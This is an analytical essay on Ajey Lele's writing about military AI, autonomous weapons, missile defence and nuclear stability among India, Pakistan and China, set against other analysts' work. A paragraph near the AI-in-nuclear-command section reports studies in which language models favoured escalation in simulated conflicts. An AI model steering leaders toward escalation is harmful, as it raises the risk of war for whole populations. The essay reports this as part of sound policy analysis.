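# Ajey Lele on military AI and strategic stability among India, Pakistan and China

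## Ajey Lele's writings and the three-way nuclear rivalry

Ajey Lele is an Indian defence analyst who writes about space, weapons of mass destruction and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). India borders two other nuclear-armed states, Pakistan and China, and has fought wars with both. All three are bringing AI into their armed forces, which raises the question of whether faster and more autonomous weapons make war among them more likely, or a small war more likely to turn nuclear. Lele has written about parts of that question since at least 2017, but in short texts for different audiences, so readers have to piece together his position.

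Ajey Lele is Deputy Director General of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a New Delhi think tank funded by India's Ministry of Defence. He began his career as an officer in the Indian Air Force, rose to group captain (the equivalent of an army colonel) and retired early to pursue academic work. He has a master's degree in physics from Pune University, a master's and an MPhil in defence and strategic studies from Madras University, and a doctorate from the School of International Studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. MP-IDSA's profile page, *Ajey Lele*, lists his research fields as weapons of mass destruction, space security and strategic technologies, and credits him with writing ten books and editing eight.

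MP-IDSA announced one of Lele's recent articles with a disclaimer that the views are personal and do not reflect the position of the institute or the Indian government. His writings are therefore good evidence of how a technically trained insider thinks about military AI, but weak evidence of what the government intends to do.

### His texts on military AI

- In November 2017 UNODA (2017), the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, published his five-page chapter on how militaries see lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.
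- In January 2019 he reworked much of that chapter into a long journal article, Lele's *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), on the history, types, law and strategic role of such weapons.
- Also in January 2019, Springer brought out the print edition of his book, Lele's *Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security* (2019), which has separate chapters on AI, LAWS and hypersonic weapons.
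- In August 2019 he wrote a brief commentary, Lele's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), on degrees of autonomy and the limits of missile defence.
- On 25 October 2021 Lele (2021) answered a reader's question on the MP-IDSA website about the Chinese military's work on AI.
- In March 2023 he wrote in the magazine *Defence & Security Alert* that AI might become a "new nuclear power", a line that survives in the institute's notice of the article, MP-IDSA's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
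- On 13 October 2025, in Lele's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), he urged India to invest in military systems and tactics built on algorithms, mainly AI and machine learning.
- On 10 February 2026 he wrote for The Wire, an Indian news site, about plans to put AI data centres in orbit.
- On 15 and 16 February 2026 he published two previews of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, both concerned with how states might govern AI.
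- On 23 February 2026, in The Wire's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he assessed what India had gained from the summit and what its declaration had omitted.
- On 6 March 2026, in The Wire's *Anthropic and AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, he criticised the American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran.

The listed works overlap, so a claim that appears in more than one of them is often the same claim repeated. The 2017 chapter and the journal article share whole passages, including much of a survey of missile defence systems, and the August 2019 commentary repeats the article's account of the levels of autonomy almost word for word. AI is only one of Lele's subjects. Much of his work concerns space, and by 23 March 2026 he was writing about India's troubled satellite navigation system.

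Lele's 2023 article offers less on nuclear matters than its title and the phrase "new nuclear power" suggest. According to MP-IDSA's summary, Lele argues that AI-based weapons have great advantages, that AI has already disrupted military technology, and that it could remake the existing global order as a "new nuclear power". This compares AI with nuclear weapons as a source of rank among states. Nuclear weapons once divided states into those that had them and those that did not, and AI could divide them again. It does not follow that AI would deter attacks as nuclear weapons do, or that it would make nuclear war more or less likely. The comparison also has an obvious weakness, because outsiders can estimate a rival's warheads to within a few dozen and detect a test explosion with seismometers, but they cannot count its military software or judge how well it works.

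Lele writes much less about the three-way rivalry itself in these texts. In the 2019 journal article, he draws his cases from the United States, Israel, Russia, Syria and the Korean peninsula and does not discuss South Asia. Pakistan appears only in a footnote, in the headline of a news story about Russia selling India the S-400 air defence system. In his October 2025 commentary, he mentions Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025, and lists unintended escalation among the dangers of algorithmic systems, but he does not name China, Pakistan or nuclear weapons. His 2021 answer is about China's armed forces but does not cover their nuclear forces.

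Lele also does not discuss nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in any of those three texts, in the 2017 chapter, in the August 2019 commentary or in his articles on the summit and the Iran war. NC3 is the set of people, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use, and it is where AI would affect nuclear decisions most directly. The omission is a little surprising, since his research fields include weapons of mass destruction. The occasions for his writing may partly explain it: he wrote one text for diplomats negotiating over LAWS, another in response to a minister's speech to start-up companies, and another to answer a reader's question about China. A claim about AI and nuclear risk among India, Pakistan and China will therefore usually be an inference, possibly a sound one, from what Lele writes about autonomy and speed in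 general, rather than a claim he makes himself.

### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Lele uses the words "deterrence" and "strategic stability" in the 2019 article without defining them. Both have fairly settled meanings.

Deterrence is preventing an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail or to bring losses that outweigh the gains. If a country keeps one missile submarine hidden at sea, an enemy could destroy all of the country's land-based missiles and still lose several cities to the submarine, so the enemy has good reason not to attack. Strong air defences can also deter an attack if the enemy expects them to stop its aircraft.

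Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for new arms. For example, two states might each have 100 missiles, of which 20 would survive a surprise attack. If 20 are enough to devastate the attacker, neither state gains by attacking and neither needs a larger force. Even a purely defensive system can weaken this stability. If one state built a defence that could stop 20 missiles, the other could no longer count on its retaliation and would want more missiles or better ones.

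Crisis stability, one part of strategic stability, means that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. A state weakens it by parking all its nuclear bombers on two airfields close to the border. Once a crisis begins, its leaders fear losing the bombers if they wait, and the enemy, knowing this, has a reason to hit the airfields before the bombers leave. Each side may prefer peace and still conclude that waiting is more dangerous than striking. Scattering the bombers over many bases would remove most of this pressure. Two rivals can live with such a weakness for decades and discover it only during a crisis.

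Escalation is a rise in the scale or kind of force used in a conflict, intended or not. The fighting of May 2025 escalated quickly. India opened Operation Sindoor on 7 May with strikes on what it described as terrorist camps, and by 10 May, when India and Pakistan agreed to stop, each had attacked the other's air bases. Those steps were deliberate, but escalation could also be unintended. For example, one side might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, without knowing that the radar also gives warning of nuclear attack, and the other side might take the bombing as the start of a nuclear strike.

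### Three arsenals and three policies on first use

The borders of India, Pakistan and China meet in Kashmir, where each country holds territory that at least one of the others claims. India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, most of them over Kashmir. China defeated India in a border war in 1962. In June 2020, a clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and India in 1974. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

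China is Pakistan's largest arms supplier, builds the JF-17 fighter jointly with it and has built most of its nuclear power reactors. No published treaty obliges China to fight on Pakistan's behalf, so Indian planners cannot know whether a war with one neighbour would draw in the other, and they have to prepare to fight both.

China sizes its nuclear forces mainly against the United States. India strengthens its own forces as China's grow, and Pakistan, which is much weaker than India in conventional arms, has to treat whatever India acquires as a threat. Some Indian weapons are clearly meant for China, such as missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometres, far more than India needs to reach Pakistan. But submarines, satellites, missile defences and most military software are useful against either neighbour. An agreement between India and Pakistan alone would not address China's buildup, which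 is India's reason for arming, and China has shown little interest in talks that would treat India as its nuclear equal.

The three countries also differ on no first use, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first. China made the pledge on the day of its first nuclear test and says it applies at all times and under all circumstances. India included the pledge in its 2003 doctrine but reserved the option of nuclear retaliation against a major biological or chemical attack. Pakistan has declined to make the pledge. Its officials present nuclear weapons as the answer to India's larger conventional forces, and in 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended for use against Indian troops advancing across the border.

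India and China have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan has declared that it might use them first against India. Pakistan's policy may well strengthen deterrence by making India more careful about sending in tanks. It also makes a crisis somewhat less stable, because short-range missiles have to be near the front to be useful, and an advancing army may overrun them there. The Indian and Chinese pledges offer some reassurance, but no one can verify a promise about future conduct, and governments can withdraw it. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, the Indian defence minister whose 2025 speech prompted Lele's commentary on algorithmic warfare, said that India had kept strictly to no first use so far and that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

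The latest estimates of the arsenals come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the SIPRI Yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. China had 620, India 190 and Pakistan 170, according to The Wire's report on the yearbook, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026). The three together hold about a twelfth of the world's warheads, and China holds more than three times as many as India. India's figure rose from 180 in a year and Pakistan's did not change, while China is enlarging its arsenal faster than any other state, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026). All of these are outside estimates, since none of the three governments publishes a count,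 and a change of ten warheads is small enough to treat with some caution.

The yearbook also lists 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first time SIPRI has put any in that category. This entry is less conspicuous but may matter more in a crisis. India has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and Outlook Business' *India's nuclear arsenal expands, 12 warheads deployed for first time* (2026) describes the change as a possible shift away from that practice. ThePrint reports that the warheads are on a ballistic missile submarine that carries out deterrence patrols. SIPRI is more cautious than the headlines. The Wire quotes it as saying that India and China "may now occasionally" mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

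If the estimate is right, the change both helps and harms stability. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so India would have less reason to fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and less reason to hurry. But storing warheads separately gave leaders time to learn more or change their minds, because crews needed hours or longer to join warhead and missile. On a patrolling submarine the two are already joined, so the government has to rely on its communications with a distant crew, and on whatever locks and procedures are in place, to prevent a mistaken or unauthorised launch. In announcing the yearbook, SIPRI (2026) warned that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising worldwide while states rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

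## How autonomy and faster decisions could affect deterrence and escalation

Lele makes his fullest argument about autonomous weapons and war between states in the 2019 journal article. He bases it on missile defence, arguing that ballistic missiles arrive so fast that a state wanting protection from them has to let machines decide when to fire. The argument is stronger for some weapons than for others, and it does not settle how a nuclear-armed neighbour would react to such a defence.

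### Levels of autonomy and human control

Lele sorts military systems into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person operates the machine remotely, as with the American Predator and Reaper drones. At the middle level, which he calls automated or semi-autonomous, the machine follows instructions programmed in advance. The Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, flies under the control of its onboard computers while people monitor it. At the highest level, the system chooses its own operations and "can even learn and adapt to new information". His example is Aegis, a US Navy combat system from the 1970s that tracks more than 100 targets at once and can automatically detect, select and attack an incoming threat.

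Aegis fits that definition badly. It applies rules its engineers wrote, and Lele himself lists it among "dumb" systems that can operate autonomously. Patil and Rawat (2025), of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, make a different distinction in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*. They count missile interceptors as automatic because interceptors react to a trigger and have worked for decades without AI. An AI system, in their account, sifts information and offers a first conclusion about what it means. On this view, the success of systems like Aegis is evidence that a narrow task can be automated to run fast, but poor evidence that an AI system could judge what an enemy intends.

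Lele also classifies weapons by people's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person authorises each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it, and with a human out of the loop, people only observe. In 2019 he thought most autonomous weapons still had a human in the loop, but he saw a trend towards on the loop and called out of the loop "still a contested concept". Armies have since moved further from human control. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones' software was searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapon systems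 (LAWS) against civilians.

The loop labels can overstate human control. A supervisor with three seconds to veto a launch is nominally "on the loop" but has too little time for meaningful oversight. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a similar objection from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who argues that the word "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight of a weapon from launch to impact.

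### The case for fully autonomous missile defence

More than 30 countries have ballistic missiles, so Lele expects potential targets to look for defences. The missiles are fast and accurate and may come as a surprise, which leaves very little time for anyone to intervene. An effective defence therefore has to decide within a split second, and he concludes that this "is only possible if the defence system is fully autonomous".

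Lele's main example is THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles in the last phase of their flight. A satellite detects the heat of a launch and sends a warning to the ground. Once the threat "gets confirmed", a long-range radar tracks the missile and the system computes its path. The best-placed battery then fires an interceptor, which destroys the missile by hitting it. Lele calls the whole process fully autonomous, but he does not explain who or what confirms the threat, which is the step where a person could most usefully intervene.

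The time available to respond depends on the weapon. Lele also describes the guns that warships use as a last defence against missiles within about two miles. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 11 seconds, and a supersonic one may need only three or four, which is too little time for a person to authorise each burst of fire. A ballistic missile that flies for several minutes leaves time for a person to watch its track and perhaps call off the interception. Lele's argument for full autonomy is therefore convincing for the last few seconds of a defence, but for the minutes before that it supports something closer to a human on the loop. He partly concedes this a few paragraphs later, when he writes that autonomy "cannot be absolute" and that militaries must keep these weapons under their effective control, but he does not reconcile this with his demand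 for full autonomy.

Analysts of the region accept the narrow version of his argument. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020) collects essays from a workshop that SIPRI held in Colombo in 2019. One of the Indian contributors, Kritika Roy, argues that autonomy could be a positive force in missile defence because interception requires an immediate response. But she warns that fully autonomous offensive weapons might frighten an opponent into believing that striking first is the best defence.

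Air defences can also fire on the wrong target. On 27 February 2019, during a crisis with Pakistan, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters near Srinagar, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. People made that mistake, so it is not evidence against automation in particular, although an automatic system with the same bad information might have fired sooner. As a partial remedy, Khan (2026), an independent analyst formerly at the Stimson Center in Washington, proposes "pause-and-verify" rules for India and Pakistan in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*. Automated air defences would need a second confirmation before widening their set of targets during an ambiguous alert, but could still fire at once at targets their commanders had already approved. This seems to suit a crowded border better than full autonomy, though it would be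 slightly slower.

### Why a neighbour may fear a shield

Lele believes that LAWS can deter attacks as well as stop them. He writes that their deterrence potential "actually exists", but that nobody has yet articulated or advertised it correctly. He gives two examples from 2017. The United States deployed THAAD in South Korea during a crisis with North Korea, and he regards the system as a deterrent there. In Syria, American forces attacked the Shayrat airbase with Tomahawk cruise missiles instead of aircraft. He thinks this was probably because Russia had S-400 air defences in the country.

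Neither case is strong. The attack on Shayrat went ahead, so the S-400 at most changed the choice of weapon. Lele himself concludes from it that the S-400 is vulnerable to low-flying missiles and to swarms. North Korea had many other reasons not to start a war. If the defences deterred anyone, they did so because they could shoot things down, not because they were autonomous.

He also acknowledges that others see LAWS as destabilising and that an arms race may follow. His own evidence supports their view: the THAAD deployment angered China, which feared that the system's radar could collect information inside Chinese territory. Lele concludes that a weapon can be autonomous and defensive and still have "wider strategic ramifications", but he does not explain how missile defence affects a rival's nuclear forces.

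The earlier example shows why. Two states each have 100 missiles, of which 20 would survive a surprise attack. Suppose one of them builds a shield that can stop 15 missiles. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 85 missiles get through, but it stops all but five of the 20 that survive a surprise attack. It is therefore most valuable if its owner strikes first, and the other state has to take this into account even if its rival has no plan to do so.

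AI could make the problem worse by helping the attacker find hidden missiles. If better analysis of satellite and drone images exposed four more, 16 would survive the first strike and only one would get past the shield. Either improvement alone would let at least five through. Real shields are much less predictable than this, and the prospect of losing even one city may be enough to deter an attack. But a government that is unsure how many of its missiles would get through has a reason to keep them ready for quick launch.

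Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani contributor to Topychkanov's volume, comes close to this argument. She points to India's layered missile defences, including five S-400 regiments bought for $5.2 billion, and to its precision missiles and improving surveillance. She concludes that AI in India's nuclear weapon systems would make it harder for Pakistan to maintain an adequate second-strike force (weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate). Chinese analysts have a similar fear about the United States. According to a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, AI could upset the balance by weakening the credibility of a country's retaliation, even without destroying its ability to retaliate.

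This is a serious gap in Lele's case, because the better his proposed shield works, the more a neighbour has to fear from it. A human supervisor would not help much, since Pakistan would worry about the interceptors' success rate, not who gave the order to fire. Advertising the deterrent could also backfire. Sial notes that because secrecy hides how much AI a rival has adopted, states may shape their nuclear postures around what they believe about it. A boastful announcement could therefore alarm Pakistan as much as a working system would.

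### The advantages and dangers of speed

In his October 2025 commentary, Lele also describes how algorithms can help commanders by combining satellite images, drone footage, sensor readings and data from cyber networks into a current picture of the battlefield, and by recommending what to do next. Commanders can then decide faster and, he argues, more accurately. He presents this as an extension of network-centric warfare, which links sensors, weapons and decision-makers to shorten the time from detection to attack.

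Lele lists three dangers without explaining them: algorithmic bias, vulnerability to manipulation by an adversary, and unintended escalation. Each could plausibly arise in South Asia. Bias might lead software trained mostly on past infiltrations across the line dividing Kashmir to classify a group of shepherds as fighters. An adversary could manipulate a system by sending false radar signals or corrupting its training data.

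Roy's essay in Topychkanov's volume compares unintended escalation to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another in ways their makers had not foreseen and the market briefly lost about $1 trillion. Automated drones and air defences on two sides of a border could also set each other off. Rival armies cannot test their systems together beforehand, and they have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading.

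Lele reports both sides of the dispute over human control without choosing between them. Supporters of human oversight argue that machines lack judgement, an understanding of context and accountability. Supporters of autonomy reply that modern war demands speed and endurance, that enemy jamming may cut a weapon off from its operators, and that algorithms may make fewer errors than people. Lele presents only two options, keeping a human in the loop or out of it. He omits a third option that he included in 2019, the human on the loop, although it is the obvious compromise for air defence.

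Keeping a person in the loop may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Khan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports, which she considers especially risky in a crisis, when deception is common and information incomplete. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds adds little judgement. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* accepts that machines can out-fly and out-shoot people but argues that deterrence still requires human judgement and the ability to imagine what comes next. Lele's commentary does not address this problem and ends by calling the advantages of algorithmic warfare "immense and undeniable".

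### How many minutes leaders would have

AI can either shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide how to respond to a missile launch. The Indian analyst Sujan Chinoy expressed a common view when he told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in September 2026 that AI is compressing decision time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). Decision time is the minutes between a confirmed warning and the moment leaders must act. It depends on the missile's flight time and on how long their own forces take to detect and assess the launch.

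The figures below are an illustration and do not describe any real missile or warning system.

| Case | Flight time | Detection | Assessment | Left for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| AI halves assessment | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| AI halves assessment, but the missile is faster | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
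| Faster missile, no AI | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | None |

In the last case, the missile lands a minute before the assessment is complete. AI doubles decision time if nothing else changes, but a faster missile more than cancels that gain. A government facing the faster missile would want AI even more, though it would be worse off than before the race began.

Eight minutes is a realistic flight time for a ballistic missile in South Asia. Malinda Meegoda, another contributor to Topychkanov's volume, puts such flight times at under 10 minutes. Topychkanov concludes that India and Pakistan are so close that they have "only a few minutes" to assess a situation, decide and act.

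The extra minutes help only if the assessment is sound. Topychkanov saw a high risk of false alarms from immature autonomous surveillance and warning systems, in a region where there is no time to check the data twice. The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be wrong. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan did not retaliate. It must have been easier to wait because there was no crisis at the time, and waiting would have been harder under a system that rewarded speed above all.

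Leaders also do not always have to act before a missile lands. India's policy of no first use allows it to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, as long as enough weapons survive and someone with authority can still order their use. Hidden submarines and protected communications would therefore give India's leaders more time to decide than faster software would. Mobile launchers also give Pakistan's leaders more time if India cannot find them, so better Indian surveillance can shorten Pakistan's decision time even if missiles get no faster.

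### AI in and around nuclear command

Other analysts have covered much of what Lele leaves out about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of the analysts considered here finds that India, Pakistan or China has given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

India has published little on AI in nuclear command. Saalman cites a 2003 official statement that gives a Political Council chaired by the prime minister the sole power to authorise nuclear use. A 2022 government report on AI in defence does not contain the word "nuclear". Patil and Rawat see no prospect of automation in India's nuclear command, control and communications in the short to medium term, because of political and military priorities and limited resources. Pakistan has what officials call a fully automated support system for strategic command. Sial says it gives leaders a constant picture of the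 country's nuclear forces, and she expects the political leadership to keep the final decision. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman observes that China's arms control white paper a year later returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems".

Patil and Rawat support Lele on conventional war, where they think restraints on autonomy may be counterproductive because an army that delays can lose the initiative. For nuclear weapons, they want to limit AI to "suggestion, not action". Lele never makes this distinction, although nothing in his texts conflicts with it. Patil and Rawat also describe an implicit consensus among the major nuclear states that no fully autonomous process should make nuclear decisions. Their evidence is a working paper submitted to a review conference of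 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India and Pakistan have never joined.

Even AI that only makes suggestions could push leaders towards escalation. Saalman reports studies in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tended to favour escalation in simulated conflicts. One proposed reason is that their training texts contain more about how wars escalate than about how they de-escalate. Patil and Rawat make a similar claim about AI in nuclear command, but both works rely on the same 2024 experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that experiment and may behave differently.

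A rule for nuclear command would also not cover the conventional forces around it. In 2020, Topychkanov and his contributors thought that military AI in the region was too immature to cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. Six years later, Khan describes AI in Indian and Pakistani surveillance, drones and cyber operations, and argues that these uses can affect nuclear stability. If one side believes that the other can find its airbases, command centres and missile units as soon as fighting starts, it may feel pressure to act first, even if people firmly control its nuclear weapons. In another of her scenarios, one side wrongly blames the other for a drone attack, and automated air defences turn the mistake into an exchange of fire.

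Khan goes well beyond Lele here by explaining how the "unintended escalation" he mentions could come about. Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She cites the May 2025 fighting, which shows how quickly a crisis between India and Pakistan can intensify, but she does not show that AI sped up the escalation.

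## China's military AI, India's position and Pakistan's likely responses

Lele describes a rival's military AI most directly in his October 2021 answer to a reader who asked what China had achieved and how this would change the way it fights. Lele (2021) replied that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sees AI as a partnership between human and machine intelligence, "with humans in a decisive role". Much of the technology comes from universities, research institutes and companies, which pass their advances in AI to the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion.

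According to Lele, the PLA wants AI to help commanders follow a battle and make decisions, and to run simulations and war games. One of its most active research fields is image recognition, which would let guided weapons identify their targets. The PLA is also extending AI to its next cruise missiles, and the air force has begun training pilots against simulated opponents controlled by AI. Lele adds that the PLA is reportedly developing autonomous weapons, including lethal ones.

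Only the pilot training is clearly in use, and the rest of the list is mostly aims and research. Lele says very little about how China would fight differently, although the reader asked about this. He also doesn't mention India, so his answer can't be used to measure the gap between the two countries. Nor does he say what a "decisive role" means. For example, generals could plan every operation themselves and still send out drones that pick their own targets.

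### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

Lele takes the phrase "intelligent warfare" from China's 2019 defence white paper. The more common translation is "intelligentised warfare", meaning war in which AI supports command, sensing and weapons. Chinese leaders present it as the latest stage of a modernisation that began with modern machinery and moved on to networks and data. MP-IDSA's *The PLA and Intelligentised Warfare*, a commentary from December 2022, gives the target dates as 2027 for an automated and computerised force and 2035 for one modernised in all spheres. It also lists obstacles, including Western technology restrictions and China's weakness in semiconductors.

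*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a much more detailed picture. It uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers picked these out of a larger set of procurement documents with keyword searches and a language model. They also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

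Many of the PLA's requests are for decision support, software that gathers information and recommends what to do. Some of these systems would scan news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. Another would control more than 80 airborne vehicles at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wants to combine satellite, radar and video data to target ships, vehicles and camouflaged soldiers. It is especially interested in detecting submarines. It also asked for a library of faked video and audio built from material in at least ten languages, and for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which borders India.

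Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values decision support partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. That makes Lele's "decisive role" for humans harder to accept, because officers whose superiors trust the software more than them are unlikely to overrule it in a crisis.

A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a system and was prepared to pay for it but, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, not that a company delivered the system, that it worked or that any unit uses it. Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. The researchers found no major weapons among them and had no access to classified purchases, so they may have missed the most important programmes. They also counted generously, including data collection and hardware that might later run AI. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the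 PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, likewise concludes that it is not possible to measure accurately how far AI has spread through China's current forces.

The requests therefore support Lele's 2021 list of what China wants, but they don't show how much of it China has. They are also two years old, and AI changes quickly.

Probasco and colleagues focus mainly on the United States and a possible war over Taiwan, but some of these tools would matter to India too. Software that finds camouflaged soldiers could be useful in the Himalayas. Better submarine detection could eventually threaten the missile submarine thought to carry India's deployed warheads, although China would first need enough sensors in the Indian Ocean. On China's own nuclear forces, Basis Point Insight's *Meeting China’s Militarisation of AI* cites Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI, who finds that AI's effect on nuclear command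 increasingly features in Chinese debates, though such debates are weaker evidence than even a purchase request.

### India's spending, equipment and claims

China spends more than three and a half times as much on its military as India does. SIPRI (2026) estimates China's military spending in 2025 at $336 billion. SIPRI's figures for India and Pakistan, as reported by the Northeast Herald (2026), are $92.1 billion and $11.9 billion, so India spends almost eight times as much as Pakistan.

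Figures for military AI are patchier. India's Department of Defence Production set aside $12.6 million a year for the armed forces' AI projects, according to OpenGov Asia. In 2023 the Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, put India's AI spending at about $50 million a year and China's at more than 30 times that, Fox News reported, which would mean at least $1.5 billion for China. The two Indian figures differ by a factor of four, presumably because they count different things, and both may leave out AI built into drones or radars. China is clearly far ahead, but nobody has shown by how much. India may spend more. *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub as Startups Hold Talks* (Kaur, 2026) describes a proposed defence AI centre costing 3 billion rupees, which start-ups were still discussing with the Ministry of Defence in April 2026.

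The systems India has fielded are a better guide to its abilities. Joshi (2026) writes in *AI in Modern Warfare* that the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023. The swarm can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving tanks, artillery and infantry bunkers. The army also has Trinetra, an application that combines operational and intelligence data into one picture for commanders.

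Joshi, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation, still thinks India is clearly behind. It has about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and expects another 20,000, while China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. These are national totals, and Joshi cautions that they measure computing power, not model quality, since a small model can sometimes match a large one. He also says India's army, navy and air force have not integrated their data, so no AI system can give commanders a complete picture, and more chips would not fix this.

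Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the command that manages India's nuclear weapons, previously commanded a corps in the north-eastern state of Arunachal Pradesh. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that a cheap, locally made AI tool had detected signs of a Chinese build-up during that earlier command. "Finally, we were able to predict the timing of their move," he said, according to RNA Media's *How Army Is Turning AI Into Battlefield Game-Changer* (2026). Neither that report nor The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* names the place or gives a date, but Joshi identifies the episode as the December 2022 clash with Chinese troops at Yangtse, in Arunachal Pradesh. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists Yangtse alongside Galwan as a clash that carried a risk of escalation.

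An older explanation for India's readiness comes from an American press report, relayed by Fox News, that the United States had given India real-time intelligence before the clash. According to Eastern Eye, the White House spokesman said he could not confirm this. Both accounts could be true, since a prediction tool needs data and American intelligence might have supplied some. For the clash itself, RNA Media mentions zero Indian casualties, perhaps meaning deaths, while Fox News reports nine Indians and 22 Chinese injured.

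The bigger problem is that neither report of Rana's speech gives the tool's record on other occasions, and a system that raised an alarm every week would also have been right that December. If the tool did work, it probably helped stability, because a quick land grab is less tempting when the defender's troops are already in place.

### How Pakistan might respond

Mirza and Mujahid (2025) set out a Pakistani view in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*. They reason from the security dilemma, in which a state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted war. In their account, India leads the AI race in South Asia and forces Pakistan to respond in kind. They also fear that India, whose economy is much larger, could exhaust Pakistan in a costly contest, so they want Pakistan to concentrate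 on a few well-chosen projects.

Some of their evidence exaggerates India's effort. In a passage on India's military modernisation, they cite its 2024 announcement of $1.25 billion for AI, but that money was for the IndiaAI Mission, a civilian programme. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that actual spending in 2024–25, the revised estimate for 2025–26 and the budget for 2026–27 add up to less than a fifth of the five-year total. Pakistani planners may still react to the announcement, since it is more visible than India's spending on military software.

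Buying from China is probably Pakistan's quickest response. In 2018 the two countries agreed to produce 48 Wing Loong II armed drones jointly, and Pakistan has also bought Chinese CH-4 drones. Turkey, a second supplier, delivered the first of its large Akinci combat drones in April 2023. If the PLA's trials produce good targeting software, an export version could reach Pakistan, and India would face similar systems on two borders. However, Pakistan would depend on its suppliers for updates and spare parts, perhaps during a crisis.

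Pakistan is also building its own expertise. In 2020 its air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, whose work includes "cognitive" electronic warfare, the use of machine learning to analyse and counter enemy signals. The army opened a centre for emerging technologies within its new Cyber Command in 2022. The sums involved are small; a national robotics centre with 11 laboratories, announced in 2018, had an estimated cost of $1.67 million. Mirza and Mujahid acknowledge that Pakistan has little money for research, weak links between universities and industry, and unstable politics.

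Cheap drones and cyber tools suit a poorer country better. A drone can be useful without hitting anything, because when an air defence battery switches on its radar to track the drone, the signal reveals the battery's location. Pakistan makes several drones of its own, including the armed Shahpar II. Mirza and Mujahid use the label "AI-enabled" rather freely, applying it even to the Shaheen III, a ballistic missile, without saying what the AI in it does.

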